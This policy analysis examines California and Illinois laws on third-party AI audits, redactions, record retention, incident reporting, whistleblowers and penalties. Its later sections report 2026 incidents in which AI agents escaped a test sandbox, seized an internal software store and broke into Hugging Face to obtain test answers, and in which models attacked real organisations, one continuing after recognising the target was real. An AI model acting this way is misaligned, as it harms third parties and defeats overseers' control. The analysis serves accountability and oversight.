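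Outside investigators still depend on developers for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Although this does not show that METR softened its findings, it shows how expensive such work can be and how much an investigator could lose if a developer withdrew its help.

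Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now favours compulsory audits more than it did. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought it was not yet obvious what would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing and auditing, with power to block the release of unsafe models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a policy framework that Anthropic released at the same time suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat.

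### AB 1405 and SB 813

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors and regulates their conduct, while SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". A separate law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

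| | SB 1047 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any third party, subject to later rules | Auditors registered with the state | Auditors the state designates as expert |
| Conflicts of interest | Left to the agency's rules | Detailed rules in the statute | The agency must consider them in its criteria |
| Payment by the developer | Not mentioned | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not tied to the result |
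| Must developers hire one? | Yes, every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Main deadline | Audit rules by 1 January 2027 | Register by 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it would cover an audit like SB 1047's. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must register first. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids an auditor to take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultancy that writes a protocol cannot later audit it. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matters under review.

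The law also requires auditors to describe in their reports any gaps in their evidence or access. A similar rule in SB 1047 would have made the auditor disclose any dispute over access to the model that left a material gap.

Some old weaknesses remain. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not require rotation, although the agency may add professional standards. Auditors do not have to pass an examination to register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could join the developer a week after finishing. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

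SB 813 is closer to model evaluation than AB 1405, which concerns compliance with the law. Verification organizations under SB 813 must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria covering technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an organization, for example over lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards.

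The bill was more ambitious when it began in 2025. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version would have let private bodies certify models as safe. In a lawsuit over harm, the court would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the scheme is relevant in such a case but does not decide it.

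SB 1047 would have required audits first and detailed rules later. California has reversed that sequence and will have criteria and a register before it requires frontier developers to hire a compliance auditor, if it ever does. Illinois's mandate takes effect in 2028, possibly a year before California's register opens, although Newsom set some earlier deadlines in a September 2026 order.

### The software industry's objection and OpenAI's support

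BSA opposed both bills. In its August letter on SB 813, BSA (2026) argued that California should not designate verification organizations before deciding which uses of AI need outside checks. It preferred international standards, internal risk management and companies' own impact assessments. It also objected that the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods.

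That last criticism has some force, because a state designation will impress customers and courts whether or not the organization has a good record. But BSA's position is awkward, since in 2025 it cited the lack of a framework for auditors' conduct as a reason to be wary of compulsory audits, and in 2026 it opposed two bills that began to create one. BSA argues that international bodies should create the framework instead, so that companies do not face different rules in each state.

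BSA also warned that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If a court may consider an audit, a developer without one may worry that its absence will count against it. BSA asked the Legislature to specify that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final law leaves this concern unresolved because it only rules out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard.

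OpenAI took the opposite side from BSA, the trade association that lists it as a member. OpenAI announced its support for both measures on the day Newsom signed them and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law obliged OpenAI to hire an auditor, so its earlier support for the Illinois bill, which does require audits, is better evidence that it accepts audits.

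## Who could see the audit report and how long it was kept

Section 22603(e)(5) and (6) of SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to keep a complete copy of the auditor's report. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy "conspicuously" and send that copy to the Attorney General, who would have seen the complete report only by asking for it.

The Attorney General would not have needed to suspect a violation, give a reason or obtain a court order to see the full report. But the bill required developers to give the office only "access" to it, did not mention a copy and set no deadline for the developer to respond. A cautious developer might have let state lawyers read the report only at its headquarters and for a limited time. The lawyers could have argued that access to a long technical report means little if they cannot take it away and study it.

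Under the July version of the bill, the proposed Frontier Model Division would have received the full reports and, according to the text on CalMatters, published summarised findings from developers' yearly filings. The August amendments would have let the public read much more of each report, but the state would no longer have received the full text automatically.

### What the developer could remove

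The bill would have let a developer redact the report only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that is confidential under state and federal law. The test would have applied to each redaction, so one sensitive page would not have justified withholding a whole chapter. A developer could not have redacted material merely for convenience, but presumably would not have had to prove that disclosure was certain to cause harm.

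The public safety ground for redaction would have covered the exact wording of requests that got past a model's weapons filter. It would probably also have covered an unfixed flaw in the security protecting the model's weights, since the bill had no separate ground for cybersecurity.

California's Civil Code defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer's method of training its filter could qualify. Developers could also have redacted legally confidential information, such as an employee's medical details or technical data under federal export controls. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor would probably not have been enough, because otherwise a developer could have made any information redactable by signing a contract.

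The bill did not allow a developer to redact the audit report just to avoid embarrassment. If the report found that the developer had skipped one of the two biological-weapons tests in its protocol, the developer could have removed the test questions, and perhaps the description of how the test works, but it should have left in the finding that staff never ran the test. The developer might have objected that this finding would show criminals where the model was untested. That objection is serious until the developer has run the test and fixed any problems it found, but much weaker afterward.

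### Who would have checked the redactions

The bill let the developer make the redactions itself, even though developers have an interest in hiding bad findings. It did not require the developer to explain the redactions, and it gave the auditor no right to approve the public version.

The Attorney General would have been the main check on redactions. With so few developers covered, the office could easily have requested every full report and compared it with the published one. If a company had blacked out its violations without good reason, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a fuller version. But the office would have had to act on its own initiative, and its lawyers would often have needed a scientist to judge whether a passage was dangerous to publish. They might also have missed a redaction, because although a "redacted copy" ordinarily shows where text is missing,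 the bill did not expressly require developers to mark the gaps.

The following year's auditor could also have checked the redactions by comparing the full 2026 report with the public copy, and listed any unjustified ones as noncompliance. But by then the redacted version would have been public for most of a year, and the same firm might have been doing both audits.

When a California agency releases a heavily redacted record, the person who asked for it can normally go to court, where a judge may read the full version in private. SB 1047 gave journalists, researchers and other members of the public no comparable right against a developer, so they could only have complained about redactions. The bill also blocked them from getting the state's copy through a public records request.

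### The public-records exemption

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request records held by state and local agencies, with exceptions. It does not apply to private companies, so nobody could have used it to obtain the developer's own copy of the audit report. But a copy in the Attorney General's files would have been a public record, and a rival company could have requested it. The bill therefore exempted from the Act any audit report disclosed to the Attorney General.

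California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify a limit on public access to records with findings about the interest it protects. In Section 8 of the bill, the Legislature found that unredacted protocols and audit reports might include proprietary information, or information about models that could threaten public safety if disclosed.

The exemption was arguably wider than this justification. The finding concerned unredacted documents, but the exemption covered any auditor's report disclosed to the Attorney General under paragraph (6), which also required the developer to send in the redacted copy. Usually this would not have mattered, because anyone could have read the redacted copy on the developer's website. But the bill did not specify how long that copy had to stay up. If a developer sent it to the state but never published it, or took it down after a month, the Attorney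 General could, on a broad reading, have refused a journalist's request for it. The constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, so a court would probably have confined the exemption to the unredacted report.

In California, an exemption normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid the agency to release it. The Attorney General could therefore have used the full report in a lawsuit, although a judge could have sealed any trade secrets in the court file.

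### The retention period

The developer would have had to keep the full report for as long as the model was "made available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years. If the developer in the example had withdrawn its model on 29 June 2029, it would have had to keep its reports until 29 June 2034.

The five years ran from the model's withdrawal, so the developer had to keep older reports longer. It would have kept the report of 16 November 2026 for about seven years and seven months, one signed in November 2028 for about five years and seven months, and one signed in November 2029, covering the model's last months on sale, for about four years and seven months. If one report covered several models, the developer would presumably have had to keep it until the period had ended for all of them.

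Developers would have had to keep the full protocol, with the dates of all revisions, and the records of their pre-release tests for as long as the audit report. An investigator in 2033 could therefore have compared what the company planned, what its tests found and what the auditor concluded about both. Five years is longer than California's usual deadline for suing under a statute, which is three years, or one year if the state is seeking a penalty.

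The bill set a fixed period of seven years for two other kinds of record.

| Record | Who had to keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit report | Developer | While the model is available, plus five years |
| Full protocol and its revisions | Developer | While the model is available, plus five years |
| Records of pre-release tests | Developer | While the model is available, plus five years |
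| Records of checks on computing-cluster customers | Cluster operator | Seven years |
| Employees' internal disclosures and the company's responses | Developer | Seven years from creation |
| Auditor's working papers | Nobody | None |

The fixed seven-year period for employee complaints is easier to apply than the period for audit reports, because nobody has to decide when a model stopped being available. It is also longer for a short-lived model. If a developer withdrew a model one year after an audit report and an employee's complaint, it could have destroyed the report after six years but would have had to keep the complaint for seven. If the model stayed on sale for ten years, the developer would have had to keep its first report for about 14 years, but could have destroyed a complaint from the same month after seven, even if that complaint best explained something the auditor had found.

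### A model used only inside the company

SB 1047 would have required a developer to get an annual audit and publish a report even if it used its covered model only to write its own software. The retention period is harder to work out in that case, because it depended on how long the model was available for commercial or public use, and this model never was.

The developer could have argued that the retention period never began and that it could delete the full report the day after publishing the redacted one. The Attorney General could have argued that the model was available for zero days, so the developer had to keep the full report for five years from its date. Someone might also argue that writing software for a business is a commercial use, but that reading fits badly with the rest of the section, which treats a developer's own use of a model separately from making it available for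 commercial or public use.

The August amendments extended the section's duties to much internal use, but the retention clauses added at the same time mentioned only commercial and public use. This looks like an oversight, and it left unclear how long a developer had to keep the audit report for a model used only internally. The most sensible answer is five years from the date of the report. The bill directed courts to construe it liberally, and the Attorney General's right to see the full report would have been worth little if the developer could destroy it before anyone asked.

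Publishing a report on an internal model might also have revealed a system that the company had not announced. The developer could have tried to redact the model's name and abilities as trade secrets. California's SB 53 requires less public disclosure about internal models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from that bill's public disclosure rules and instead required developers to give confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic listed these summaries among the bill's requirements when it endorsed SB 53.

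### Weights that nobody can recall

Suppose the developer releases its model's weights for anyone to download, then deletes its download page on 29 June 2029. Thousands of people still have copies, and other websites still offer them. The retention clause did not specify who had to be making the model available. If only the developer counted, it could have destroyed its audit reports in June 2034. If other people offering the model counted too, the five years might never have begun.

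The developer could also have argued that the copies on other websites did not count, because the retention clause mentioned only "the covered model" and those copies were legally derivatives. But a company that sells access to a chatbot also runs copies of its model on many servers, so on this reading the clause would hardly have applied to ordinary commercial products either.

The better reading is that the developer had to keep the reports indefinitely. People could still do harm with copies of the weights, and the reports would be evidence of what the developer had done to prevent it. The words "foreseeably public use" also support this reading, since a developer that releases weights can foresee that people will keep using them. It is a little unfair that the developer could never have ended the duty itself, but it only had to store a few documents.

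### No deadline for publication

The bill gave developers 30 days to publish a revised protocol but set no deadline for publishing an audit report or sending it to the Attorney General. A developer that received its report on 16 November 2026 could have posted it that week or waited until after it launched its next model the following spring.

A court would probably have required publication within a reasonable time, though a dispute over what was reasonable could easily have lasted longer than the delay itself. The Attorney General could have cited the 30-day deadline for protocols as a guide. The developer could have replied that the Legislature would have set a deadline here if it had wanted one.

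The omission of a date may have been an unintended result of the August amendments. The Frontier Model Division would have set the date for the yearly filing that included the report, and the Legislature removed the date when it dropped the Division. The Government Operations Agency might have set a new date in its audit rules, but its mandate covered the auditing process, and a developer could have argued that publication came after that process ended.

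### The Illinois rules

Illinois filled this gap in 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large frontier developer has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The period does not begin until then, so a developer could still spend months arguing with its auditor over a draft.

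The Illinois law is also stricter about redactions. It requires them to be "necessary", not just reasonably necessary, to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the developer can without revealing the protected information. The developer must also keep the redacted information for five years.

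SB 1047 would have given officials stronger access to the audit report than Illinois law does. In Illinois, the agency and the Attorney General may ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions, so they may get little beyond the copy they already have. The law separately exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

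The Illinois retention rule closely resembles California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, gives the period as the life of the model plus five years. The statute's wording is "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and deploying a model means making it available to a third party. A model that never leaves the company therefore raises the same difficulty as it did under SB 1047. The separate rule on redactions mostly solves this, because the developer must keep the redacted material for five years and the rest of the report has been published.

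The Illinois wording refers to "a" frontier model, not the model that the auditor examined. Read literally, it would prevent a company that always had some frontier model on the market from ever discarding an audit report. A court would more likely tie the retention period to the models the report covers.

### The auditor's working papers

An auditor's report summarizes a larger body of material, such as interview notes, test outputs and drafts. SB 1047 did not require the auditor to keep that material, although the Government Operations Agency could have required this in its audit rules. Federal rules require auditors of publicly traded companies to keep their working papers for seven years.

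The auditor's working papers would have mattered most when someone doubted a favourable report. To prove that an auditor had knowingly lied, the Attorney General would have had to show what the auditor knew at the time. Interview notes in which an engineer admits that a test never happened would be much better evidence of that than the finished report. The bill did not expressly forbid an auditor to throw such notes away after signing the report.

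Illinois does not require auditors to keep working papers either. It also lets developers limit what goes into those papers by restricting note-taking and copying and by requiring auditors to review materials on the company's premises. These precautions make sense when the materials include instructions for defeating a weapons filter, but a developer could also use them to leave the auditor with little evidence to support a disputed finding. If working papers reach state officials, the Illinois law exempts them from public disclosure.

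### How much the public should have seen

In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) argued that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether AI companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found. It thought transparency would make companies accountable and help the industry learn, "with very few downsides". Anthropic was arguing for transparency in general, not audit reports in particular, but an audit report would have addressed that complaint more directly than a company's own account.

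Anthropic (2024) had been more guarded a month earlier, in its July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It worried that the bill's broad whistleblower protections could lead to leaks of intellectual property. It asked that developers publish their protocols "redacted as appropriate" and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing them and various other documents with the state. The August amendments adopted much of that proposal and applied it to audit reports too.

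Trade secret protection conflicts with the hope that companies would learn from each other's audit reports. If a report described an unusually good way of testing a model for weapons knowledge, other developers would benefit from reading it, but the method's value to them would also help its developer claim it as a trade secret. Publication would therefore have exposed bad practices more effectively than it spread good ones.

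The safety argument against publishing the full audit report is stronger than the commercial one, because a thorough report would list the safeguards that fail and the attacks the company cannot yet stop. But many likely findings, such as a late notice, a skipped test or a compliance officer without real authority, would be of almost no use to an attacker. That is a good reason to publish a redacted version instead of keeping the whole report secret.

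It is less clear whether the state should have received every full report automatically. Officials cannot properly judge a redaction without seeing the text it hides, but a government archive of every leading developer's weaknesses would have been an attractive target for foreign spies. Letting the Attorney General see full reports on request was a reasonable compromise, provided the Attorney General made such requests.

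The bill did not require developers to explain their redactions, which is harder to defend. A note such as "test questions removed for public safety" gives an attacker nothing useful, and it would have let the public and the Attorney General judge which redactions to challenge.

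## Compliance statements, incident reports and employee disclosures

Besides annual reports from auditors hired by the developers, SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General three other sources of information: a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, a report within 72 hours of a safety incident, and disclosures from employees. Any of these could have revealed something an audit had missed, and an audit could have exposed a false statement or an unreported incident.

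### The officer's statement

The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the statement of compliance. The California Legislature required it to contain at least:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the developer's own assessment before release;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
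- a description of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, any testing done to support the statement, and contact details for outsiders the officer had relied on.

Unlike the officer's statement to the Attorney General, the audit report did not include an assessment of whether the protocol might fail. An auditor could have correctly found that a developer had followed a good protocol exactly, while the officer correctly told the Attorney General that a skilled attacker might still get past it.

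The officer's description of how they verified compliance would have been the easiest part of the statement to compare with an audit. Suppose a chief technology officer states in June 2026 that staff ran both biological-weapons tests in the protocol, and an auditor reports in November that they ran only one. Carelessness is the likely explanation if the officer listed only a summary from the product team among the materials reviewed, but it would be harder to believe if the list included the test logs.

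The enrolled bill no longer required developers to attach their latest audit report, so an officer could have signed the compliance statement without reading the report, although the list of materials reviewed should have shown this.

The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer first released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The public could therefore have used a new model for up to 30 days before the developer filed a statement. Further statements were due every year while the model remained in commercial or public use.

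A company that used a model only internally would therefore have filed just one statement, and its yearly audits would soon have been more up to date.

The bill did not require developers to publish their compliance statements. It exempted protocols and audit reports from the California Public Records Act, but not compliance statements or incident reports. A journalist could have requested those from the Attorney General, who would have had to rely on the Act's general exemptions to withhold them, such as the one for the office's investigative files.

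### The penalty of perjury

For much of 2024, an officer who knowingly signed a false certification would have risked prosecution for perjury under the bill. The California Legislature's 8 April version expressly applied that penalty to a developer's certification, made before training, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in a model. The section on yearly certifications did not mention perjury. A later April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended the penalty to yearly certifications. The Legislature's 3 July version kept it for those and for the certification due within 30 days of release. Calvin lists the penalty's removal among the amendments of 15 August.

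Perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state something they know to be false. An officer who certified compliance knowing that staff had skipped a required test might have committed perjury. If a weapons filter failed after an officer had honestly thought it adequate, the officer would not have. Critics had made the penalty sound much harsher than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes how Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

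After the amendment, California's ordinary rules on lying in documents submitted to the government would have applied. Brookings thought the change might not make much difference, because perjury convictions are rare. It would probably have mattered more to the person signing, since even a remote risk of prosecution is a good reason to check the test logs before signing.

The enrolled bill expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, but it contained no matching rule for the officer's compliance statement. The Attorney General could have argued that a knowingly false statement did not satisfy the duty to submit one, or relied on other laws.

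### What counted as a safety incident

The California Legislature defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm "by means of" one of these:

- a model autonomously behaving in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit how people can modify the model;
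- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The phrase "by means of" could mean either that the incident itself had to be on the list or that the incident had to make a critical harm more likely to come about in one of the listed ways. The first reading makes more sense, because the theft of a model's weights is an event a company can report but does not by itself injure anyone.

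The April version had no general test of increased risk, but it limited reportable autonomous behaviour to "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". By July the Legislature had removed the words "sustained" and "unsafe" and added the risk test, which became the main limit on which incidents developers had to report. Without it, a developer might have had to report every incident in which a coding assistant deleted the wrong file.

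The word "demonstrably" suggests that the developer needed some evidence, not just a theory, that the risk had risen. But the definition set no minimum increase, so on a literal reading a small but provable rise in the chance of a catastrophe would have qualified. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such chances.

### When the 72 hours began

The developer would have had to report within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The second trigger would have stopped a company from delaying its report until it finished investigating. It would also have covered a company that had the relevant facts but failed to draw the obvious conclusion.

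The bill did not specify whose knowledge of an incident started the reporting period, which included weekends. Courts normally treat what employees learn in the course of their duties as known to the company, so the period could have started when an engineer understood what had happened, before any executive heard about it.

The reporting duty covered the developer's covered models and the derivatives it controlled. A developer did not have to report a stranger's misuse of a downloaded copy of its open model. The enrolled text let the developer decide what a report contained. Under the July draft, the proposed Frontier Model Division would have published anonymised versions of incident reports, but the enrolled bill did not assign this task to anyone.

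An auditor who found a reportable breach in the company's security logs but no matching report to the Attorney General would have had to list the omission. An incident report that arrived soon after a favourable audit would have given the Attorney General a reason to request the full audit report and check whether the auditor had examined the control that failed.

### Employee disclosures

Section 22607 prohibited developers and their contractors from preventing an employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against an employee for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the information indicated a violation of Section 22603 or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not use a confidentiality clause in an employment contract to prevent these disclosures.

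The protection for disclosures about risk was broader than the audit, applying even if the company had broken no law and even if the model was too small or cheap to be a covered model. California's Labor Code already protected employees who reported suspected violations of law. It less clearly protected a researcher who thought a fully compliant company was about to do something dangerous, and an auditor checking compliance might have had nothing to report in that case.

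The bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, unpaid advisers and contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm, and it might have covered auditors. If it did, a developer that dismissed its auditor to avoid an unfavourable report could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop the auditor from showing the draft findings to the Attorney General.

The bill would also have required developers to offer a reasonable internal process for anonymous complaints. Employees could use it if they believed in good faith that the company had broken the law, made misleading statements about its protocol or failed to tell employees about known risks. The company had to send the employee monthly updates, so it would have needed a way to message someone it could not identify. At least once a quarter, it had to share complaints and its responses with officers and directors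 not implicated in them. It also had to keep these records, which an auditor could have asked to see when assessing internal controls.

The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, or a summary of one, after concluding that doing so would serve the public interest. That office would have made the redactions, whereas the developer would have made them in an audit report. The public could therefore have read an employee's account of a skipped test even if the company had redacted the auditor's finding about it. However, the office would have had to remove anything exempt under the Public Records Act, which might have included passages copied from the full audit report.

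### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how the reporting rule might have worked if the bill had been in force and the models involved had met its compute and cost tests.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to its later technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 10 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

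That model's status would not have exempted OpenAI from the duty to report incidents. A developer could have used a model for reasonable evaluation without filing a compliance statement, but the reporting duty had no such exception.

The breach fits the category of a critical failure of controls well, because the barriers between the agents and the internet failed. It probably also counts as autonomous behaviour that no user requested. One could argue that the agents were only solving the hacking exercises OpenAI's researchers had given them, by unexpected means, but the researchers had not asked them to break into another company.

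It is less clear whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like an electricity grid, and the breach caused far less than $500 million in damage. OpenAI could also have argued that the incident only revealed an ability the models already had and did not add to the danger. The stronger argument is that a model with that ability is more dangerous loose on the internet than contained, and the agents had shown that they would attack real systems to finish a task, so the breach was probably reportable.

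The harder question is when the report was due. OpenAI's chronology gives several possible starting points.

| What OpenAI's staff had learned | Date in 2026 | Report due, if this was enough |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May |
| Responders traced suspicious network scanning to a hacking evaluation | 27 June | 30 June |
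| Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store | 5 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI detected further suspicious activity | 19 July | 22 July |
| OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 23 July |

OpenAI could have met either of the last two deadlines by sending the Attorney General its public announcement. The administrator-level takeover of the software store on 5 July looks like a critical failure of controls, because the store was supposed to give agents packages without giving them internet access. OpenAI took the store offline that day, which supports an argument that the risk had passed, but it restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day a report would have been due.

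OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Under SB 1047, the reporting period could still have begun, because it depended on the facts the company had, not on whether its leaders understood them. The significance is easier to see in hindsight, though, and on 27 June responders might reasonably have seen only a test in which agents misbehaved inside the company's own network, with no threat to the public.

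Employees could have filled that gap. A member of the team that noticed the unauthorised internet access in May could have gone to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking its protocol or that the model was dangerous. An auditor in the autumn would have had the logs and could have asked why the staff on call on 27 June advised that the test did not need to stop.

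### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

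In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

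Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were carrying out their assigned task under a false belief. That is a decent argument against calling the behaviour unrequested, though a weaker one for Opus 4.7. It does little to rebut a finding that controls failed, because the bill's definition covered administrative as well as technical controls, and nobody had properly checked whether the test machines were offline.

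The main dispute would again have been over the risk test. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the damage was limited. The malicious package is the strongest case for reporting, because it ran on systems that neither the model nor anyone at Anthropic had chosen. The research model's break-in is the weakest case, because the model stopped by itself.

Anthropic found evidence of possible internet access on Thursday 23 July and identified all three incidents on Friday. A report would have been due on Sunday if Thursday's evidence was enough to start the reporting period, or on Monday 27 July if the period began with Friday's findings. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations that Monday and published its account on 30 July.

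The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed it. SB 1047's reporting period began only when the developer learned of a possible incident, so a company that never read its test logs might never have had to report. Other parts of the bill would have had to cover this gap. Failing to monitor dangerous tests could have counted as a lack of reasonable care, and an auditor could have criticised that failure without knowing what the logs contained.

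### Narrower definitions in later state laws

California's current law, SB 53, did not cover the incidents of July 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

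The deception category excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI's test as expressly excluded. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was harder to meet. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

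SB 1047 would not have required injury or deception, and its risk test was easier to satisfy because the increase in risk did not have to be material. KQED reported that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

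California also relaxed the deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours, as in SB 1047. A short deadline helps if officials can warn other potential victims or go to court quickly, but it takes staff away from stopping the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. SB 1047 would have allowed this because it did not prescribe the contents of the 72-hour report, but it would not have required the fuller report.

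SB 53 gives companies more confidentiality in return. The law exempts incident reports and employee reports from the Public Records Act, and developers file incident reports through a confidential state channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. That protection may make companies franker with officials, but the public may learn of an incident only if the company or the state discloses it.

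## Civil penalties measured by the cost of training compute

An audit report, an incident notice or an employee's disclosure might have persuaded the Attorney General to sue. Section 22606(a)(1) of SB 1047 capped the main civil penalty at 10 per cent of the model's training-compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for any later one. The penalty would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed a threat. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) summarised the bill while Newsom was considering it and gave both percentages without this condition, which made the penalty look easier to incur than it would have been.

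Both percentages were maximums. The bill set no minimum penalty and gave judges no list of factors for choosing an amount. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), courts decide whether a civil penalty is unconstitutionally excessive by considering the defendant's culpability and ability to pay, and by comparing the penalty with the harm and with penalties under similar laws. A profitable company that had deliberately skipped a weapons test would probably have paid far more than a start-up that had misread a test result.

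### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, the least that could bring a newly trained model under the bill. Suppose also that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent from a cloud company. Training would take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost about $139 million. The maximum penalty would be $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one.

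The assumed speed is realistic for 2024. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, has a theoretical peak of just under 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so the example assumes that developers achieve about 40 per cent of that. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours and 3.8×10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. That is about 3.4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a little slower than the assumption. The $2 price is illustrative, because cloud prices vary a good deal between suppliers and over time.

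| Model and assumptions | Training-compute cost | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, $2 per chip-hour | $139 million | $13.9 million | $41.7 million |
| The same model at the speed Meta achieved | $162 million | $16.2 million | $48.7 million |
| The same model at $3 per chip-hour | $208 million | $20.8 million | $62.5 million |
| The same model at $1.40 per chip-hour | $97 million | Not covered | Not covered |
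| 10^27 operations, $2 per chip-hour | $1.39 billion | $139 million | $417 million |

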